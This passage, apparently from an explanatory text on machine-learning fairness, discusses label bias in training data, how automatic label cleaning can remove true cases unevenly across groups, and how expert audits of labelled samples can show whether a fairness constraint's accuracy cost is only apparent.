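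Cleaning the labels automatically can introduce new bias. A common method removes examples whose labels a model scores as unlikely. In a study of credit default, *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) found that such a filter removed real defaults at different rates for different income groups. A model trained on biased labels may score the correct ones as unlikely.

### Checking whether the cost is only apparent

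The company in the hiring example can't tell from its records that the managers were wrong. If they had been right, and only 50 of B's 200 applicants were qualified, the data would look the same. Equal opportunity would then lower true accuracy by 2 points, and equalized odds by 10. To show that the accuracy loss is only apparent, a developer needs evidence from outside the dataset that the labels are wrong.

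A developer who knows that the labels contain errors still needs to know how often actual positives and negatives are mislabelled in each group, whether the errors depend on the features, whether some people are missing from the data, and whether the true base rates differ between groups.

One way to detect label bias is to have experts check a sample. *GFLC* (2025) describes a method for medical data in which a clinician verifies a small subset of the labels, for example by reading patients' charts, and a model learns the pattern of errors from that subset. The checks have to be independent of the original labels, since a reviewer who shares the original labeler's prejudice would confirm the same mistakes.

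Estimating the true violation can take many checks. Suppose a larger company has the same error rates, checks 150 random applicants from B whom managers rated unqualified, and finds that 50 are qualified. The 95% interval for the share of wrong labels is about 26% to 41%. If the TPR is known to be 80%, the earlier formula gives a true FPR in B between 12% and 26%.

Comparing the true accuracy of two classifiers is easier, because the difference depends only on the people they classify differently. The company's unconstrained and equal-opportunity classifiers disagree only about applicants in B who passed the test. If the company checks a random 50 of these applicants and finds that about 40 are qualified, accepting the group clearly raises true accuracy, even though it lowers accuracy on the recorded labels by 2 points.
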